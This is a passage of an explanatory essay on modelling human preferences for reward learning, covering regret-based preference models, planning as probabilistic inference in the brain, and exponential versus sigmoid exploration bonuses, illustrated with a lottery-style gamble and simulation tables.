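People who compare two recorded segments of behaviour may judge either how well things turned out or how good the decisions were. Preference training, including DPO, usually models their choices as a softmax over the segments' summed rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that this model can predict a preference for a bad decision with a lucky result, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

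They propose scoring segments by regret instead. The regret of an action is the value lost by taking it when the agent will act optimally afterwards:

regret(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

Here V* and Q* are the optimal values under the ordinary Bellman backup. A segment's regret is the sum of its actions' regrets, and people should prefer the segment with less regret.

Suppose one segment shows the gamble that pays 10 or −1, and the other the sure payment of 1. The gamble's expected value is 0.1, so its regret is 0.9 whether it wins or loses.

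| Result of the gamble | Prefers the gamble, summed reward | Prefers the gamble, regret |
|---|---|---|
| wins 10 | 99.99% | 29% |
| loses 1 | 12% | 29% |

The regret model gives the same 29% as the expectation backup with softmax choice, because Knox and colleagues remove the effect of lucky and unlucky transitions from the score. If they left it in, regret would also reward the winning gamble.

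One study tested two models of human preferences, one based on regret and the other on summed reward, in a grid world, using an interface that first taught people the task. The regret model predicted people's preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it led to policies that matched human interests better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that another measure, the change in expected return, also fits human preferences better than summed reward does.

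However, the grid world's transitions were deterministic, so the experiment doesn't show whether people ignore luck. Regret had a different advantage there, because it accounts for where a segment leads. If every step has a reward of −1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it have the same summed reward, but only the steps away have positive regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training and the questions they see.

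If people judge decisions but the program treats their judgments as being about outcomes, it can mistake the quality of a decision for a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error. In the gambling example, the program would assign −0.9 to both a win and a loss and 0 to the sure payment. It would still correctly avoid the gamble, but would learn nothing about the size of the prize. If the chance of winning rose to 50%, the gamble would be worth 4.5 on average, but the program would still avoid it.

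### Planning as inference in the brain

People could plan by probabilistic inference without being risk-seeking. Solway and Botvinick, in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* (2012), propose that the brain assumes reward will occur and infers which policy best explains it. They argue partly by analogy with vision, where many theories hold that the brain infers which scene produced an image. They also link the parts of the model to brain areas, such as reward to the orbitofrontal cortex.

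Their model represents the size of a reward R as the probability of a yes-or-no event:

p(reward event) = ½(R/R_max + 1)

R_max is the largest absolute reward. This definition of success is linear, so it gives a risk-neutral ranking. The model keeps the ranking risk-neutral over several steps by averaging the steps' probabilities instead of multiplying them.

In the gambling example, a reward of 10 produces the event with probability 1, a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, and a reward of −1 with probability 0.45. The gamble therefore produces the event with probability 0.505, compared with 0.55 for the sure payment. If the two options start with equal probabilities, one round of inference gives the sure payment a probability of 52%. If each round starts from the previous round's result, that probability reaches 99% after 54 rounds.

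The inferred outcomes are still optimistic. In one simulation, an action yields a preferred food 5% of the time, but conditioning on reward raises this probability to 8%. For the gamble on 10 or −1, the probability of winning rises from 10% to 20%, a far smaller increase than under the exponential backup at α = 1. Solway and Botvinick stress that this optimism doesn't affect the model's choices.

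They connect it with the illusion of control, people's tendency to be more optimistic about outcomes when they choose their own actions. In a 1975 study by Ellen Langer, people were more confident of winning a lottery if they had picked their own ticket, even though all the tickets had the same chance. The usual explanation is that choosing makes people feel they control the outcome. An experiment that recorded both forecasts and choices could help distinguish the theories. The linear model predicts optimistic forecasts with risk-neutral choices, while the exponential model predicts distortions in both.

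Solway and Botvinick's evidence is mostly simulations that reproduce earlier findings. For example, monkeys choose less consistently between two amounts of juice when the amounts are close in value, and the model does the same after the researchers add random variation to its rewards. The simulations show that planning by inference is compatible with known behaviour, but not that brains work this way.

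### An exponential model of exploration

*Not all uncertainty is alike* compares two definitions of success in simulations of exploration. An agent chooses 200 times among four options whose average rewards drift and whose individual rewards are noisy. Exploring an option is more useful when its average changes quickly, and less useful when its rewards are noisier, because each reward then reveals less about the average.

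With an exponential probability of success, the agent scores each option by

m + Σ/(1 − γ)

where m is the estimated average reward, Σ is the variance of the agent's belief about that average, and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95, the exploration bonus is 20Σ. The table shows the average discounted loss compared with always choosing the best option, over 1,000 runs.

| What differs between options | Exponential | Sigmoid | No exploration |
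|---|---|---|---|
| drift and noise | 163.8 | 39.2 | 59.5 |
| mainly noise | 196.9 | 74.0 | 84.5 |
| mainly drift | 551.4 | 103.3 | 323.3 |

The exponential agent did worse than an agent that never explored. Its bonus depends only on the total uncertainty about an option, regardless of whether drift or noisy payments caused it. The sigmoid version reduces the bonus when payments are noisy.

These results don't directly measure the risk premium of the exponential backup, because the agent scores an option by its average reward after assuming success, not by its certainty equivalent. For a single payment with noise variance s, assuming success at α = 1 gives an average of m + Σ, while the certainty equivalent is m + (Σ + s)/2. The agent's score leaves out the s/2 bonus for noisy payments that makes the exponential backup risk-seeking. The agent does poorly because it is too optimistic about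 uncertain averages.

The paper also predicts that someone who mistakes noisy payments for real change should explore badly, returning again and again to noisy options. A simulated agent that made this mistake explored those options 2.6 times as often as one that could tell noise from change. The paper reports no tests of its exploration predictions in people.
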